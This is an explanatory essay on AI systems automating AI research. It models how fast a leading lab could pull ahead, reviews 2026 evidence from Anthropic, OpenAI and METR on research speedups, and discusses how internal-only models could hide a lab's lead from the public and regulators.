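Ordinary leaks would help followers less if the leader's AI systems made most of the field's discoveries. If secrets last six months, raising the leader's share of discoveries from 30 to 90 per cent lengthens its lead from 1.8 months to 5.4. Secrets might also last longer, because fewer employees would know enough to take them to another company. But followers can rent the leader's public models and use them in their own research, unless the leader stops selling access.

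More chips would also help a follower catch up. If it has twice as many as the leader, it can run twice as many AI researchers, and in the model it finishes each doubling in half the time. A follower that automates three months after the leader would then catch up three months later. That is soon enough if r is 1.2, because the leader needs about nine months to reach the physical limits, but too late if r is 1.5, because the leader needs less than five. Large American companies could catch up this way, but Chinese developers could not, because they have far fewer chips.

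A follower with no more chips than the leader, no access to the leader's ideas and no better methods of its own stays behind until the leader slows down. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) say a software explosion would probably concentrate power in one country or company. They expect power to be more widely spread if the explosion also depends on AI improving and manufacturing chips, since that would involve many countries and industries.

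### The evidence from 2026

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" causes a lot of confusion. Two members of Cunningham's group describe its different uses in a 2026 note for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Some people use it whenever AI helps to improve AI, which has been happening for years. Others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth, or for AI that improves itself without people.

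Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Leading" meant working under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figure doesn't measure how much faster research became. If that 26 per cent took no time and everything else went at its old pace, research would be only 1.35 times as fast.

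The company's other findings fit a modest acceleration. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In its September system card, a report on a new model's abilities and risks, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace due to AI.

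Software engineers at Anthropic have sped up much more than research as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite company figures showing that each engineer added roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set priorities. This was OpenAI's own assessment. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the system completed successfully had needed human intervention. The writer Ramez Naam argued the same month that results on OpenAI's real research tasks were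 flat.

Outsiders have trouble checking such claims. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. But insiders can misjudge the speedup too. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines Anthropic's risk report from February, warns that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from staff surveys. METR also thinks Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automates all of it.

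METR has tried a more direct test, using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1 per cent improvement, most of it spent on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models the highly optimised program and up to $10,000 of compute to improve it. AI agents had so far made only small contributions. The contest is narrow, but it tests whether AI can keep finding improvements after people have found the easy ones, which the explosion model depends on.

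Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They estimate that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to a model's ECI score. For the process to keep accelerating without more people or chips, those points must then speed up research enough to bring the next improvement sooner. Their condition is

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1.

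With a return of 1, each extra point must raise research productivity by about 15 per cent for acceleration to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released the older model in February 2025, the evidence that AI made engineers faster was inconclusive. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The economists think that figure is probably too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points works out at only 9 per cent a point. They therefore conclude that self-sustaining acceleration has not begun.

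That average could hide a recent change. If the last eight of the sixteen points had produced the whole fourfold gain, productivity would have risen by 19 per cent a point over those eight, above the threshold. But if research became at most twice as fast, as Anthropic's August report suggests, the same assumption gives no more than 9 per cent. The negative conclusion looks right for most of 2026, though it could soon be out of date. Cunningham and colleagues note that the share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. They expect the effect of each ECI point to be rising, and say in the METR note that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

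The public record fits a gradual change. The best ECI score rose at a steady rate until September 2026, even as Anthropic reported a huge increase in the share of research that Claude led. The two leading models in November were above that trend, but two models are too few to show that the pace has changed. Faster research would also take some months to show up in released models.

### A lead that outsiders can't see

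A laboratory can use a new model in its own research long before it offers the model to customers. If the delay is three months and progress continues at the ordinary pace, the public sees technology that is three months old. If progress is ten times as fast, the same delay leaves the public behind by what would ordinarily be two and a half years of progress.

Public rankings could even show the wrong company in front. Suppose one laboratory is three months ahead of its rival but keeps each model private for six months, while the rival releases its models immediately. The rival would appear to be three months ahead. If progress were ten times faster, both its apparent lead and its actual lag would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

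A company would have good reasons to keep its best automated AI researcher for internal use. Competitors couldn't train their own models on its answers, and chips that would have served customers could run experiments instead. The company could maintain its revenue by selling an older model.

Regulators who watch only hardware could miss a software explosion, because it needs no new data centre. Forethought proposes that companies measure their software progress and disclose it to trusted outsiders. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide their research spending between people and different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. A sharp rise in the compute a company uses to run AI researchers would be an early warning, even if its products hadn't changed.

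### If every laboratory automates at once

Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes all the major American laboratories as automating their research at the same time, and predicts that each one's effective workforce will grow from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two. The laboratories are starting from similar positions. In March, 22 points separated the best models of four American companies on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers (Stanford HAI, 2026). With that gap, voters would prefer the top company's answer to the fourth company's about 53 per cent of the time.

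If automation multiplied every laboratory's speed by the same amount at the same time, AGI would arrive sooner but nobody would overtake anybody.

But the gap in ability would still grow, and the multipliers probably wouldn't be equal. If two laboratories are seven weeks apart when the leader automates and r is 1.2, the leader's software is about three times as good by the time the follower automates too. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could become large differences in capability and power.

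Automation would also change which laboratories have an advantage. Suppose a company has 30 per cent of the field's best researchers but only 10 per cent of its chips. If AI systems of similar quality take over the research everywhere, the company's share of the research workforce falls towards 10 per cent. That is a serious problem for a small team like SSI, whose main advantage is its people. Such a team would need either an idea that much larger numbers of AI researchers had missed or enough chips to run a large AI workforce.
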